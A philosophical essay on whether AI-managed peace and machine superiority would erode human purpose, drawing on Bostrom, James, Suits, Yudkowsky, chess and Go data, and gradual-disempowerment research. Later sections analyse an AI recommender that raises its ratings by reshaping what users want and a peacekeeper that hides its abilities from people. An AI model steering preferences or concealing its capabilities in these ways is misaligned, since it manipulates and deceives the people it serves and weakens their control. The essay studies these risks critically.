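These people may have lost their purpose, or only a source of pleasure and pride, depending on what purpose requires. If it required being irreplaceable, hardly anyone would have it now. When a nurse resigns, for example, her hospital hires another. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* raises this objection after considering increasingly strict requirements for a purposeful life. The reviewer doubts that anybody in Bostrom's utopia could make a unique and interesting contribution that affected many living people, but points out that most people today don't either. They get by, and few of us would call their lives pointless.

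A defender of the argument can answer that a worker still makes a difference if only other workers can replace her. Suppose that a region has 100 nurses and enough work for 110. If one resigns, her hospital may fill the post within a week, so her own patients hardly notice. But the new nurse has left a job elsewhere in the region, which now has 99 nurses for the same amount of work, and some other patient waits longer. At level 4, where machines could fill every gap at no cost, no patient would be worse off even if all 100 nurses resigned.

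This answer shows that the two situations differ, but few nurses think about their work in this way. Their sense of purpose seems to come from patients' thanks, from colleagues and from doing the job well, and much of this could remain even if their work became unnecessary. Yet these rewards may depend on believing that the work is needed. If a supermarket told a cashier that a machine rescans everything after her, and that her till stays open only to give her something to do, she would probably feel humiliated, even if her customers were as friendly as before.

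Perhaps, then, purpose requires making a difference, whether or not someone else could have made it. Hammerton attributes a view of this kind to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who holds that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that actually produces value. Deep redundancy would make that impossible. Bostrom asks why it would not be enough to love and appreciate what is good, which his utopians could do better than we can. Hammerton objects that Bostrom shows this is a possible theory of meaning but does not defend it against its rivals. The cashier's case also counts against this theory, because she would not feel much better if her employer advised her to appreciate the rescanning machine.

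Mathematicians also reply that theorems were never the main difference they make. In a September letter quoted in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, twenty-five Fields medallists wrote that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls human understanding the product of the work, and theorems and proofs its residue. If so, machines have not separated effort from outcome, because nobody can understand a theorem for someone else. But this reply works better for students than for researchers, who wanted to give understanding to others. Gowers suggests that mathematicians might select from the many AI results and explain them in books, but then asks why a future model could not write the ideal textbook for each reader. And if AI systems could edit brains, as Bostrom supposes, even students would not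 need to make the effort.

The least demanding view is that effort has a point as long as the person cares about what she is doing. Richard Taylor defended something like this in *Good and Evil* (1970), using the example of Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone up a hill forever. Taylor argued that if the gods had also given Sisyphus a passion for rolling stones, his existence would have had a meaning for him, even though the stone would still have rolled back down. Susan Wolf replied in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010) that the passion must also be for something worthy of it. Mathematics easily meets that condition. *Math after AI* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, remarks that number theory would have been beautiful even if it had never led to cryptography.

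The mathematicians' grief is compatible with this view, even though they care about mathematics as much as ever. Many of them cared about discovery in particular, and nobody can discover what is already known. The mathematician Terence Tao said after the October release that one cannot unhear a spoiler. A walker who loves the hills loses nothing when a machine climbs faster, while a doctor who wants her patients to recover gets her wish but has no part in it. How much purpose people lose when machines make them redundant therefore depends on what they care about, and those who want to be first or to be needed lose the most.

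What people care about can also change. Gowers compares theorems without authors to stars, most of which have no names, and suspects that people might be content with the change once it was over. Their grandchildren, who had never hoped to discover anything, would not miss doing so. This should reassure anyone who thinks that purpose is only a matter of caring. Nietzsche, however, would have recognised the grandchildren as what he called last men, people who are content because they no longer strive for anything.

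### Caring as a skill

If caring is enough for purpose, AI systems could still do damage by making people less able to care. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, argues that this is the real danger in enfeeblement. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had warned that the loss of know-how would leave people as "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". Rousse adds that people might also lose the ability to find things that matter to them and to commit to those things.

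Rousse treats caring as four skills rather than a feeling. The first is receptivity, the ability to be struck by something without looking for a cause, as when a man notices one winter how seldom his elderly neighbours leave their homes. The second is articulation, which he achieves when he turns his vague sense that something is wrong into words that other people on the street recognise. The third is commitment under uncertainty, which he shows by offering to hold a lunch every Sunday without knowing whether anybody will come. The fourth is coordination, which he needs when he asks two friends to cook, they promise to, and one of them forgets, so they have to sort it out between them.

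An AI system could detect the loneliness from phone records, draft the invitation, predict who would come and book the caterers. The lunch might well be better, but the man would have practised none of the four skills. Rousse argues that these skills fade without practice, and that systems which settle every ambiguity and select the best option remove the occasions to practise them. Unlike the mathematicians, who are grieving over a redundant purpose, someone who had lost these skills would not care about anything enough to grieve.

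Rousse reports no measurements, which the argument needs. People who never make promises may plausibly become bad at keeping them, but practice in one part of life may protect the ability in others. A man raising two children might lose none of this ability by letting software manage his diary. Rousse also stresses that caring is morally neutral, since members of a drug cartel care a great deal about their business. Fukuyama's rebels care too, so a society could preserve all four skills and still be violent.

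This kind of loss could start long before level 4, with software that writes people's messages and arranges their meetings, because it does not depend on machines doing everything better. It is also easier to avoid than redundancy. Rousse wants designers to build systems that help people put their own concerns into words and keep their own promises. For the Sunday lunch, a system could tell the man how many of his neighbours live alone and leave the invitation to him.

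## The view that striving can continue in a managed peace

Perhaps AI systems could end war and hunger and still leave people plenty to do, just as software can help with a Sunday lunch and leave the host to invite the guests. Premise 3 of the argument is that nothing would adequately replace the opposition, need or stakes that the systems remove. Critics of this premise have proposed replacements ranging from hard labour to games, and some think a peacekeeper should deliberately hold back.

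### Hard labour instead of war

In *The Moral Equivalent of War*, the American psychologist William James (1910) conceded more to the defenders of war than most pacifists do. He said that hardly any American would vote to erase the Civil War from the nation's history, though none would start another to gain a similar heritage. He agreed with the militarists that a life with no use for toughness would be contemptible. He thought a fear lay behind their talk of glory, that people formed by pain and danger would degenerate in comfort. He also thought pacifists had no answer to this fear, because people in their utopias worked only to avoid poverty. He concluded that "a permanently successful peace-economy cannot be a simple pleasure-economy". From level 3 of AI-managed peace, even the fear of poverty would be gone, so the problem he described would be worse there than in the socialist future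 he expected.

James denied that only war can form character, since priests and doctors learn to put duty before comfort without it. He thought pride in a conquering nation was one form of a more general competitive passion, and saw no reason why people could not come to feel as proud, or as ashamed, of other things about their country. To train them, he proposed conscripting all young people for a few years into an "army enlisted against Nature". They would wash dishes and work in coal mines and foundries, on fishing boats in December, and on the frames of skyscrapers. The rich would learn what work their comfort depended on, and fewer people would have to do such work all their lives.

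In *The Moral Equivalent of War*, a study of James's essay, Fischer (2018) argues that the plan to enlist young men against nature was a minor variation on ideas common in the peace movement of the time. The outbreak of war in 1914 discredited the movement's assumption that "civilized nations" were leaving war behind, but the proposal does not depend on that assumption. The United States later tried something similar with the Civilian Conservation Corps, which put about three million young men to work in forests and parks between 1933 and 1942. But they volunteered, mostly because their families needed the wages, so the scheme shows little about what hard service would do for people who were already comfortable.

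James also held that a man's qualities gain dignity when he knows that his community needs his service. At levels 1 and 2 his conscripts would have plenty of necessary work, and even at level 3 they might have nursing. At level 4 machines could mine the coal and wash the dishes, so the conscripts' work would be unnecessary, like that of the cashier with the rescanning machine. Unlike her, they would not be free to resign.

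### Games

Effort at level 4 would need a purpose that did not depend on anyone needing the result. The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that games have one. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The easiest way for a golfer to get the ball into the hole is to carry it there, but the rules make her hit it with a club from hundreds of yards away. She accepts the rules only because they make golf possible. A woman who swims across a river because the bridge has collapsed is not playing a game, since she would rather use the bridge.

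Suits then imagined a utopia in which machines supply every good on request, including knowledge. One man there wants to build a house that he could have at once, and another wants to investigate a scientific question that the machines can already answer. By Suits's definition both men are playing games, because they choose the slow way for the sake of the activity. Carpentry and science would therefore continue as something like sports. Suits concluded that playing games is the ideal of human existence, since it is what people would do once they had everything else.

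Suits's definition of a game answers the argument from redundancy more directly than James's army does. Deep redundancy makes obstacles unnecessary, but the obstacles in a game were already unnecessary, so people could still play. Suits saw that people might not accept this answer. Near the end of the book, his hero has a vision in which the builders and investigators decide that lives spent on mere games are hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better and that solved problems need solving again. Finally, like Fukuyama's rebels, they revolt, but they do it by banning the machines and going back to work.

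The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky took up the same problem in a series of essays in 2008 and 2009 on "fun theory", his name for the study of what would make life in a utopia worth living. He argued that life, like a video game, should not simply become easier, and that designers should replace tedious difficulties with better ones. In "Free to Optimize" he argued that people should live under rules they can understand and use to steer their own lives, rather than under a powerful being that improves their lives case by case. In "The Amputation of Destiny" he criticised the Culture novels of Iain M. Banks, in which people live pleasantly among machine Minds that do nearly everything important. He wanted either to keep such minds out of the activities in which people compete or to create people who would not mind being outclassed.

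*Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?*, a later essay in the same tradition, suggests how much difficulty to keep. It says people should face "real decisions that have real consequences" and be able to fail, but a good future would end senseless death, and a brief lapse of judgement would no longer bring a horrific and irreversible punishment. For instance, a teenager who looked at her phone while driving might lose her licence but would keep her legs. The essay calls the problem tricky and offers no formula. One commenter doubts that a solution exists even in principle, because people want incompatible things.

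### Purposes from other people

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom accepts games as part of the answer, but he also looks for reasons to strive that people don't invent for themselves. Many of these come from other people. A review on the blog Bayesian Investor notes that much of the book describes how social interaction could supply purpose. Suppose a woman wants her granddaughter to sing at her eightieth birthday, and to learn the song by practising, as she did herself. The granddaughter's love for her is a reason to practise. A machine could sing better, and brain editing could teach the girl the song in a second, but neither would give the grandmother what she asked for.

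Bostrom thinks that traditions can create reasons in the same way. Carpenters rebuild the main buildings of the Ise shrine in Japan every twenty years, using old techniques. Robots could build identical ones, but a community committed to continuing its ancestors' practice might not count that as continuing it. As with the father at the school play, it matters who does the work, even at level 4.

Purposes of this kind fail if they exist only to keep someone busy. The grandmother has to want the song. If she has no interest in music and asks for it because she worries that the girl is idle, the request is a kinder version of the cashier's job, and the girl might feel just as foolish on finding out. Similarly, a tradition can give reasons to people who value it, but not to a committee that sets one up to relieve boredom.

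On a New York Times podcast, Bostrom offered children and healthy, well-off retired people as evidence that people can live well without working. A Substack essay, *Nick Bostrom’s AI Utopia Sounds Like Hell to Me*, replies that children can play because adults work, and that adults expect them to work too when they grow up. Its writer learned to despise freeloaders in a student fraternity whose new members washed dishes and cleaned bathrooms. But a freeloader leaves his share of the work to other people, and if machines did all the work, nobody else would have to do his share. The remaining objection is that people grow by providing something of value to others. The granddaughter's song meets that need to some extent, though it would not satisfy a surgeon who wanted to save lives.

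In *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, David Chapman (2026) argues that little would need replacing if advanced AI turned out surprisingly well. A eucatastrophe is a sudden turn that averts disaster. He expects meanings to change, as they always do. An event that once dominated someone's life comes to seem minor, and people forget the public quarrels of a few years ago and find new things to care about. He thinks that only a minority find their work itself meaningful, while many more enjoy the company, and that an improved form of village life could preserve the company without the tedium.

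New concerns have replaced old ones before, but always among people who still had crops to harvest and children to feed, so the past is a poor guide to a world in which machines do all of that. Village life is a doubtful model for the same reason, since villagers were close partly because they needed each other's help to bring in the harvest.

Chapman's view of hope could also weaken the drive that the argument is meant to protect. Some people fear that they would have nothing to look forward to once AI could satisfy every desire. Chapman calls hope "a dysfunctional ploy" that distracts people from the present, and thinks losing it might be good for them. That may be sound advice about contentment, but a woman who starts a ten-year project usually hopes to finish it. If she lived only for the present, her days might be meaningful while her drive faded.

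### Chess after the engines

Chess is the best-known pursuit that people have continued after machines surpassed them. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and no human can now compete with the best chess programs. According to *Chess is booming* (Averre, 2026), Chess.com grew from 35 million accounts in June 2020 to more than 277 million in November 2026. Its users played almost 2.8 billion games in the third quarter of 2026, or about 30 million a day.

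The number of accounts is a poor measure of commitment. Berliner Zeitung's *Präsident des Weltschachverbands* reports that about ten million of the site's more than 290 million members play each day. Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, told Averre that most of the newer fans play a couple of games a day on their phones and that hardly any buy books. Playing this way is a pastime and lacks the long, sustained effort that drive involves. Official tournaments are better evidence because they take whole days and serious preparation. Berliner Zeitung also reports that the rating list of the international federation, FIDE, grew from about 352,000 players at the end of 2019 to more than 500,000 in 2025.

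Averre credits the boom to the pandemic, smartphones and the Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit*. Unbeatable chess engines therefore probably did not cause it, but they did not prevent it either. Nautilus finds the same pattern in running and watchmaking. People still respect marathon runners even though a car could cover the distance in about twelve minutes. After cheap quartz watches made mechanical ones obsolete, Swiss firms survived by making theirs more intricate. Some of these watches now contain a device invented in 1795 to correct pocket watches for gravity, which today serves only to display the maker's skill. The craft continued, but employment in the Swiss industry fell by about two thirds between 1970 and the mid-1980s.

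The evidence from the board game Go is also mixed. Lee Sedol, one of its greatest players, lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later. ITPro's *Go champion quits because of "unbeatable" AI* reports his explanation that even the best player in the world would now be below "an entity that cannot be defeated". He later said the defeat had meant his "entire world was collapsing", according to The Star's *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024). Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go* reports that by March 2026 he was speaking of an era of collaboration, though he was demonstrating an AI company's product at the time.

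Most of his compatriots did not give up the game. The Dong-Ilbo's *‘알파고 쇼크 이후 10년’…바둑계서 찾은 “AI는 못하고 인간만 할 수 있는 것은?* (2026), a Korean article on the decade since the match, gives estimates that the number of South Koreans who can play Go fell only from about 9.2 million in 2015 to 8.83 million in 2023. But this figure would stay high for years even if no child took up the game, because people rarely forget the rules. The professional Kim Ji-seok told the newspaper that fans care more about watching two people do their utmost to win than about seeing the correct move. Some of the social life around the game has gone, though. Segye Ilbo's *프로기사 연구 모임 시들… ‘AI 스승’에 대국 공부* reports that professionals used to study together, and that a long-established study group declined once each player could learn from a machine.

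Players can even restore a contest with the machine by handicapping it. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked Go player, beat the program KataGo after starting with two extra stones on the board. Segye Ilbo's *‘인간은 끝났다’던 알파고 쇼크…이세돌 이후 10년, 신진서 290수가 쓴 ‘인간의 반격’* (2026) describes the 290-move game. The handicap is an unnecessary obstacle in Suits's sense, though it hinders the machine instead of the human, and it would have to grow as the machine improved.

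Correspondence chess shows what happens when players may consult engines during a game. They have days to consider each move, and the Washington Times (2016) reported that 87 per cent of the games in one world championship final ended in draws. Edwards, who won a later final, writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that strong events now regularly end without a single win. One of his own wins came from his opponent's clerical error. Face-to-face chess has avoided this because its players may train with engines but may not consult them during a game.

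None of this shows that games alone could fulfill people. A nurse who plays chess on the bus gets her sense of being useful from the hospital, so she needs only amusement from chess. Even a professional player supports a family with her winnings and lives in a country with elections, illnesses and wars. Nobody has yet observed people who had only games left. Chess was also never useful, so engines could not make players feel less useful in the way that machines might for people who work in medicine. The figures therefore count against the claim that people drop an activity once a machine surpasses them at it, but not against the claim that people need some of their activities to matter.

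### Leaving things undone

The rule against using engines during a chess game suggests how an AI peacekeeper might leave room for human effort. It is unclear whether a well-intentioned system would adopt such limits unasked, but people could impose them.

The simplest limit is to stop at level 2, where the system only prevents violence. Another is to reserve certain fields for people. For example, the law might require that young children have human teachers or that judges be human. Correspondence chess shows that a reserved field needs a rule against machine help and a way to enforce it, which is easy in a tournament hall but hard when a mathematician is working in a study.

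A system could also decline some requests. If a man asks it to write an apology to his sister, it might ask him what he regrets and leave the writing to him. He may resent this, and he can go to another system if one will write it. Letting him set the limits himself would be less high-handed. He could tell his system not to write personal letters for him, even if he later begs it to. One reader of *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?* suggests going further by having the AI think like a game developer. It would learn what each person wants to achieve and how difficult she wants it to be, then adjust the world so that she could succeed with an amount of effort she found satisfying.

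Whole communities might opt out. A valley, for example, could refuse automated farming and medicine while the peacekeeper guarded only its borders. Its people would still need their own farmers and doctors, and would keep skills that everyone else had lost. Finally, an assembly could review the peacekeeper's mandate every twenty years. If the assembly cannot agree, the mandate may become permanent by default if it continues, but a single deadlock could bring back war if it lapses.

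### Three cases

The effect of these limits depends on what is at stake. A minimal peacekeeper only stops violence, while a comprehensive one also removes hardship and solves any problem it can.

If two states claim the same mountain pasture and one sends troops, the minimal system disables the troops' vehicles. The governments must then negotiate, go to court or live with the disagreement. Diplomats, historians and herders may spend thirty years on the dispute, and their effort has a point because nobody has settled who gets the pasture. But stopping the troops favors the state that already holds the land, which no longer has to fear losing it and has little reason to compromise. The system may therefore protect an old theft. A duty to accept the ruling of a human court would reduce this problem and keep the decision in human hands. The comprehensive system settles the dispute before the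 troops move, as in the quarrel over the dam, so the herders get a fair settlement sooner but nobody has to learn how to reach one.

Suppose that a fungus destroys a region's wheat. The minimal system has no instructions about wheat, but it will stop hungry people from breaking into a merchant's granary, since that is violence. A machine that protected the grain while people starved beside it could hardly be called well-intentioned. The comprehensive system predicts the fungus and distributes resistant seed, and the farmers never learn they were in danger. A better design, between these two, would feed everybody but leave the farmers to save their farms. They would have to identify the fungus, breed resistant wheat and persuade sceptical neighbours to plant it. They could fail and lose their land, but nobody would die.

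In the last case, two laboratories are racing to cure a disease that kills 200 people a day. The minimal system stays out of the race, though it may have to inspect both laboratories if the research could also yield a weapon. The comprehensive system already has the cure and publishes it. If the laboratories would have needed five more years, reserving the field for them would lead to 200 × 365 × 5 = 365,000 deaths, which no scientist's sense of purpose could justify. Another reader of *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?* says more bluntly that no sane person would refuse to push a button that eliminated cancer.

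If the laboratories were racing to decipher an ancient script instead, a delay of five years would hurt nobody, and the system could withhold the answer. But the approach has a serious weakness, because the problems society can reserve with little harm are also the ones on which the least depends. The reader who wrote about the cancer button noticed this too, and suspects that even a theoretical puzzle absorbs people more when civilisation is at stake. Reserved fields could preserve curiosity, rivalry and skill, but they could preserve the purpose of someone who wants to save lives only if other people went on dying.

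Nautilus offers scientists some comfort by noting that early Western scientists were not discouraged by their belief that God already knew the answers to their questions. If an AI system's discoveries were too strange to understand at once, people might spend generations interpreting them, as they would after meeting an advanced alien civilisation. The comparison with God is limited, however, because these people would know that they could ask the system for the answer and get it the same day, which early scientists could not do with God.

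### False stakes and unchosen hardship

Stakes may feel false if someone could remove them at will. A farmer who knows that a machine could save her wheat from a fungus may feel that the machine is making her fight it. In the essay "Harmful Options", Yudkowsky argued that a video game with an easier route always in view would probably be less fun, even for players who never took it.

Hundreds of thousands of people walk up Snowdon in Wales each year, although a railway runs to the summit. The train does not spoil their day because they came for the walk, whereas a farmer works to get wheat and would resent any unnecessary struggle. A reader called ErickBall draws a similar distinction in the comments on *the other side of the tidal wave*, a post about life amid abundance. He thinks people have an excellent record of creating artificial scarcity so they can enjoy striving against it. He concedes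 that purpose "in the most profound sense" may be hard to produce artificially, but doubts that most people feel much of it anyway.

A peacekeeper could make the stakes real by limiting its own power to intervene. If it could help farmers only after a parliamentary vote that took six months, this year's wheat would depend on the farmers. But the delay would also hold up help if they failed and a famine followed. The peacekeeper could instead hide its abilities, as Calvin guesses the Machines do in Asimov's story. People would then be striving because of a lie, and would probably feel worse than the cashier if they discovered it.

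Someone must also decide how much hardship to permit. Letting each person choose her own level works for mountaineering and mathematics, but most hardship affects other people too. If a farmer chooses to risk a crop failure, the baker who depends on her grain shares the risk. A vote would let the majority impose its preference on the minority, whether for more hardship or more safety. If the AI system decided, people would lose influence over one of the most important questions about how they live, so the attempt to preserve their purpose would disempower them.

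Those who suffer the hardship may not have chosen it. Suits's definition of a game requires a voluntary attempt, so a man who goes hungry because a peacekeeper thinks adversity is good for him is not playing one. James's conscripts would not be playing either. James could reply that they owed their work to a society that needed it, but that reply would fail at level 4.

Opting out seems to solve the problem of consent only for adults, who can leave the valley if they dislike its hard life. A six-year-old with appendicitis cannot leave, and she did not choose her parents' principles. In 1972 the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, but American judges regularly order blood transfusions for children whose parents refuse them on religious grounds. A peacekeeper could draw the same line by leaving the valley's schools alone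 and sending a machine surgeon for the girl. The valley would then need its own doctor less, and the doctor would know that a better one was always available at the border.

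## The view that a well-aligned AI would prevent the loss

If AI systems already knew what people would regret losing, nobody might have to decide how much hardship to leave in the world. Opponents of the argument can therefore appeal to alignment, meaning that an AI system pursues what the people it serves want. Suppose people knew in advance that AI-managed peace would drain their drive or purpose. Opponents can argue that if people would reject such a peace, a system that imposed it would be misaligned, because it would be acting against their considered wishes. If people would accept it, opponents can argue that it is unclear what has gone wrong, because people would be getting what they wanted and would know what they were giving up.

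However, a loss that people choose for a good reason is still a loss. A woman who lets a surgeon amputate her leg to stop an infection has chosen well, but she no longer has the leg. Informed people might likewise give up some of their sense of purpose to stop children dying in wars, and miss it for the rest of their lives. So even if the dilemma succeeds, it shows only that the AI did not wrong them.

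People would also disagree. A refugee might gladly accept a peace that a mathematician would refuse, and they have to live in the same world. Anyone who relies on the dilemma needs a way to turn many people's wishes into one decision.

### Considered wishes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the fullest attempt to describe an AI that serves people's considered wishes rather than their momentary ones. In its example, Fred wants a diamond and chooses box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" is for box B, since he wants the diamond, so a helper who simply hands him box A has not helped him. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to work out the volition of humankind, meaning what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The AI would act on these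 predicted wishes where they agreed.

The predictions could fail if a person's future wishes are unpredictable, contradict one another, or are too remote from her present outlook for her to understand. Yudkowsky thought such problems should weaken the case for steering people towards a particular future much more than the case for keeping them out of one. Under this rule, fairly modest agreement among people's wiser selves would be enough to veto a peace that left everyone listless. But before he finished the essay, he demoted the rule to something the AI might adopt later, because he feared it would make a flawed starting design too hard to replace.

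Yudkowsky also discusses a case much like AI-managed peace, Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), in which robots protect people from harm so thoroughly that people have almost nothing left to do. He counts this as a disaster in which "the future of humankind is lost". He blames designers who give an AI a few admirable aims, such as safety, and leave out the many other things people care about, such as liberty. The AI he proposes would instead give humanity "a breathing space to grow up" until people could decide matters by direct vote.

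One reader, Samantha Atkins, objected that this would still be an alien gift that fixed what humanity could not. Yudkowsky replied that the programmers and their donors were human, so humanity would be solving its own problems at a very abstract level. That is little comfort to people who wanted to take part, such as the mathematicians who grieved in October 2026 even though they knew OpenAI's staff were human.

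The essay describes an aim but not a method for achieving it. If the dilemma depends on an AI that can predict what billions of people would want after years of reflection, it offers no reassurance about AIs that can't.

### Following instructions

An AI could instead do what people ask or approve of at the time, which is much closer to how companies build their systems now. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that such a system could satisfy every request and still leave people with less and less control over their lives.

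Their argument starts from how the system chooses what to recommend. It picks whatever it expects a person to rate most highly, given her goal. But her goals and ratings depend on what has happened to her, including the system's earlier advice. The system can therefore get a high rating by finding a better way to give her what she wants, or by changing what she wants into something easier to provide. The harder her problems are, the greater the advantage of the second method, and the system's objective doesn't penalize it. The system can do this without seeking power or lying. She is also unlikely to complain, because she can feel in control without being in control. According to one theory in neuroscience, the brain produces that feeling by comparing the result it predicted with the result it observes. A person who gets what she expected may therefore feel in control even if someone else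 steered her towards expecting it.

Mitelut and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated person who chooses 10,000 times among four options with the same average reward. When the value she places on each option drifts at random, she keeps choosing all four. They then add an AI that recommends the option it estimates she values most and raises the value she places on it by 1/200 of the size of the random changes. Over time she chooses almost nothing else. She also collects more reward than before, so measuring her success would not reveal a problem.

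Such a small nudge can matter because random pushes mostly cancel out. Ten thousand random pushes typically move a value by about 100 times the size of one push (the square root of 10,000). Ten thousand nudges in a single direction, each 1/200 as large, move it by 50 times the size of one random push. But the narrowing follows from the assumption that advice makes an option more attractive. Real people often get bored, take offence or ask a friend, which the simulated person cannot do.

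The proposed remedy is to score each recommendation separately for its effect on the goals that remain open to people. Suppose a woman values painting, her shop and local politics at 4 each, and some advice would raise the shop to 13 but reduce the other two to 0. The advice looks good on a simple total, which rises from 12 to 13. Mitelut and colleagues want to penalise such losses, but their formula multiplies the remaining value of a diminished goal by a penalty factor. When no value remains, the penalty is zero and the total is still 13. Subtracting twice the value lost would work better here, because the loss of 8 would reduce the total to 13 − 16 = −3.

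Other problems are harder to fix. Mitelut and colleagues think AI systems would have to do this scoring because people cannot foresee the effects, so the systems would decide which freedoms mattered. They concede that modelling the effects on everyone may be intractable, and suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a rough substitute. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) cites work by Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner showing that an AI built to increase one person's power can reduce that of bystanders.

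If someone would object once she understood what an AI's advice was doing to her, the AI is failing her considered wishes, and a defender of this view can call it misaligned. But the defender must then give up the more modest idea that an AI is safe when it does what people ask. This matters in practice because an AI peacekeeper that removed a man's difficulties one by one, each at his request, would pass most ordinary tests of good service.

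### Preferences that fit the peace

People who grow up in a managed peace may approve of it because they have never known anything else. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when someone has adjusted it to what she can get. Jon Elster discussed such preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen used the idea to explain why people in severe poverty may say they are content, and why their saying so does not settle whether they are well off.

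A twenty-year-old woman born sixty years into the peace might never have had to persist at anything. If someone asked whether she would like more to depend on her, she might say that it sounds unpleasant. Anyone who uses the dilemma to treat her acceptance as proof that nothing has gone wrong is using the peace's own effect on her to justify the peace, even if nobody manipulated her.

Perry (2023), in *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea*, challenges extrapolated volition. She argues that no list of human values holds in every environment, because people form their values through experience, culture and "not a little trauma". She describes someone who keeps choosing harsh friends in an unconscious attempt to win her parents' love. If asked about her values, this person would talk sincerely about safety and affection, but she would keep looking for both in the wrong places. Perry would rather build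 software that asks people questions until they notice such patterns themselves.

If Perry is right, what people would want after growing up further together depends on the conditions they grow up in. Fifty imagined years of comfort might lead someone to the opposite view of the peace from the one they would reach after fifty years of struggle. Yudkowsky advises leaving the options open in such cases, but a peacekeeper cannot do that for long. It must either stop the next war or let it happen, and children will grow up in the world that results.

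Yet present-day preferences are adaptive too. People may admire toughness because their ancestors had to be tough. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) notes that the modern Western belief in individuality and freedom as sources of meaning would have baffled people in many earlier cultures. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. An American of 1800 who saw the year 2000 might have recoiled from interracial marriage, and Yudkowsky thinks something about even a very good future would horrify us. Our dismay at contented descendants is therefore weak evidence that something has gone wrong with their lives.

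A better test would let people compare the two ways of life. The young woman could spend two years farming in a valley where people had refused automation, learn how her upbringing had formed her tastes, and then choose where to live. If she went home to the managed city, her preference would deserve more weight than before, although two years away could not undo the influence of the twenty years before them.

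No one can make such a comparison between the beginning and the end of a slow change. If each of ten generations gave up a tenth of the difficult things it had inherited, the last would be left with about 35 per cent of what the first inherited (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). No generation would have made a large sacrifice, though the first might have refused a loss of 65 per cent.

Because of adaptive preferences, the woman's acceptance of her life does not prove that it is harmless, but they do not prove that she has lost anything either. To show that she has, a critic needs an account of a good life that does not depend on her own judgment. Nietzsche's objection to the last men relies on such an account, but a defender of the dilemma can reject any account of this kind.

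### A loss that nobody chooses

In the dilemma, a single AI chooses whether to impose a listless peace. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process they call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence without any human or machine having chosen that outcome.

People influence large institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people also have a less visible and perhaps greater influence because the institutions cannot run without them. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income pays for labour, and consumers account for around 70 per cent of spending. Consumers have money to spend mainly because someone needs their work. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxes and tend to be less responsive to their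 citizens. Even harmful ideologies have needed living followers, which has limited the damage they could do.

AI could end the dependence of firms and governments on people through a long series of sensible decisions. A firm replaces its purchasing staff with software because its competitors did. A ministry automates its benefits office to cut delays. A student who expects machines to do accountancy by the time she qualifies studies something else, or nothing, so human ability may shrink before machines take the jobs. Each system may do exactly what its owner asked. Attempts to correct the result can make it worse. For instance, state support for people who have lost their wages makes them dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

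In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are rich, crime is low and public services work well. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI systems to draft and even interpret the laws. Police systems predict unrest and prevent it, which keeps people safe but makes effective protest impossible. It would be hard to tell this society from AI-managed peace at level 2 or above.

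Most published responses accept the outline and refine it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems working alone. If such teams win because they are faster, even though their work reflects human values less well, the drift could begin while people are still working. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes losing influence from permanently losing any realistic way to regain it, and points out that dependence need not lead to either, just as a patient who depends on a surgeon can still sue him.

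Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, is more critical. He objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes only feedback that makes matters worse, as though societies would slide towards disaster without noticing or fighting back. People respond to a technology according to what they think it means, just as depositors who believe a rumour of insolvency can bring down a sound bank. He therefore expects the mere prospect of advanced AI to cause movements, counter-movements and perhaps major conflict, any of which could change what happens. Kulveit and colleagues say that intervention is still possible, and they do discuss resistance, but they expect companies and states to use their growing power against it.

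Jedlička's objection is a reason to think an unopposed slide is less likely in a world like today's. It is weaker for AI-managed peace, because a peacekeeper would suppress some of the conflict that Jedlička expects to correct the course, and because at level 4 even a general strike would inconvenience nobody.

A defender of the dilemma can answer that alignment should apply to society as a whole. If informed people would reject the drift, then a society that drifts is misaligned even if every AI in it behaves well. Kulveit and colleagues also use the word in this wider sense, but they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for achieving it. Aligning individual systems, which is what most people mean by a well-aligned AI, would not be enough. A single powerful peacekeeping AI might stop the drift by, say, restricting automated hiring or keeping machines out of the courts. But it would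 then need authority over the economy, the law and perhaps culture, far beyond what it needs to prevent war, and people would depend on it even more.

### A kind master

Even an AI that served everyone's considered wishes might leave people less free. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), the French political thinker Alexis de Tocqueville imagined a new kind of despotism that could arise in democracies. "An immense and tutelary power" keeps citizens safe, meets their needs and manages their affairs. It aims to keep them children, whereas a father's authority prepares them for adulthood. It softens their wills instead of breaking them, until they are like a flock of hard-working animals with the government as their shepherd. Tocqueville thought people would console themselves with having elected their guardians, so their consent would not have reassured him.

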